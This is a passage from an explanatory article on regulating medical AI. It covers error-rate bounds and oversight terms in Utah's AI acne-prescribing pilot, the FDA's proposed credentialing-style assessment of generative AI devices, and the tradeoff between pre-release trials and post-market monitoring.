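|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 | 39% |

One bad prescription among the 500 would raise the upper bound to just under 1%. The bounds are also much weaker for particular groups of patients. Doctors usually advise against retinoids, a common type of acne treatment, during pregnancy. If 10 of the 500 patients were pregnant and the AI treated all of them correctly, it could still be wrong for about one pregnant patient in four.

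The physician's reviews mainly test the AI's decisions, and a reasonable decision can still turn out badly. Acne treatments often take six to twelve weeks to work. If Nolla signed up 50 patients a day, it would reach its 500th patient in ten days, before anyone could know whether the first patients' skin had improved. Requiring a minimum time at each stage, as well as a minimum number of patients, would prevent this.

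Weekly samples often miss rare errors, though they are good at finding common ones. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, 1% of them are wrong, and the physician checks 20. Each week's sample has about an 18% chance of including a wrong one, so finding the first would take five or six weeks on average. By then about 11 patients would have received a wrong prescription. If Nolla changed the model, it would be sensible to return to an earlier stage.

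These limits seem acceptable for acne creams. Most mistakes would cause irritation or leave the acne untreated, and a patient can stop using a cream. The same plan would be reckless for warfarin, because people could die if 0.6% of doses were dangerous.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also limits the pilot to 12 months unless the state extends it. Nolla may use the AI only for the services in its approved proposal, and any change to the proposal needs written approval from all parties. Unlike the software developer in the Alabama case, Nolla cannot use its terms of service to avoid liability for harm caused by the AI's output. The agreement is explicitly not a state endorsement of the technology.

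### An assessment modelled on doctors' training

The FDA is considering a more general version of this approach for generative AI devices. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency's August 2026 discussion paper, which describes an assessment "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed". Medical schools examine students on a range of skills and then watch them work under supervision, because they cannot test a student on every patient they might meet.

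Testing a device would likewise begin with a large set of cases. Innolitics lists ten areas that the FDA might examine, including whether the device recognises emergencies, stays within its intended use, indicates uncertainty, asks useful follow-up questions, calculates doses correctly, and gives consistent answers when someone rephrases the question. The device would lose marks for sending too many people to hospital as well as too few. The maker would set the pass marks in advance. Graders could include other language models, but all graders would have to be independent of both the maker and the foundation model's developer.

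The second part, which the FDA calls clinical confirmation, could take five forms, from least to most rigorous: tests on past patients' records, a silent trial, conversations with actors trained to play patients, clinicians' review of real cases, and a study that follows patients forward in time. A low-risk device might not need the follow-up study. The agency would judge risk by how independently the device acts and how serious a mistake could be. In one FDA example, an AI that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without supervision is less risky than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

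Hall Render notes that the FDA would assess the finished device, not only the foundation model inside it. This would improve on most published tests, because a company's instructions and safeguards can change the answers. Actors playing patients could also show whether a device asks for missing facts, although a trained actor may describe symptoms more clearly than a frightened patient.

The comparison with doctors has a weakness. Examiners can test a student on a sample of skills because human abilities tend to go together. A student who recognises severe asthma in conversation, for example, will probably recognise it in a multiple-choice exam. Three of the models in the asthma experiment recognised it in conversation but not in multiple-choice form. A licensing exam for AI would therefore need many more versions of each case than an exam for people.

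Much of the plan is also undecided. Covington points out that the FDA does not say how much testing each level of risk would require. Lenz considers the proposed methods reasonable but notes that the paper does not explain how makers should set the requirements that pass marks depend on. The FDA has asked for advice on sample sizes.

### Weaker evidence before release

The paper's most contentious question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device before release if monitoring afterwards is strong. There is a good case for doing so. Any affordable trial will miss most rare harms. Innolitics argues that monitoring can catch failures nobody could have predicted, and that pre-release studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Delay can also harm patients who would have benefited from the device, some of whom will ask an unregulated chatbot instead.

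The main argument against relying on monitoring after wide release is that it detects a harm only after people have been injured, and may never detect one that looks like ordinary illness. CAST could detect the harm of two heart drugs because it had a placebo group. Once every clinic uses an AI tool, there is no similar group of patients treated without it to compare against. Hospitals may also have reorganised their work around the tool by then, which makes it harder to withdraw.

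These arguments apply to different harms. It is reasonable to leave the rarest harms to monitoring, because a study before release would probably miss them. It is much harder to justify leaving common harms, such as a higher rate of missed diagnoses, to monitoring when a limited release with a comparison group could detect them. For a high-risk device, the FDA could allow such a release based on test cases and a silent trial, and require the comparison before wider sale.

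An end date would make the exchange safer. FDA authorisations normally don't expire, so if a company neglected its monitoring, the agency would have to act against a product already in use. Under an agreement like Utah's, the company's permission would expire unless the regulator extended it.
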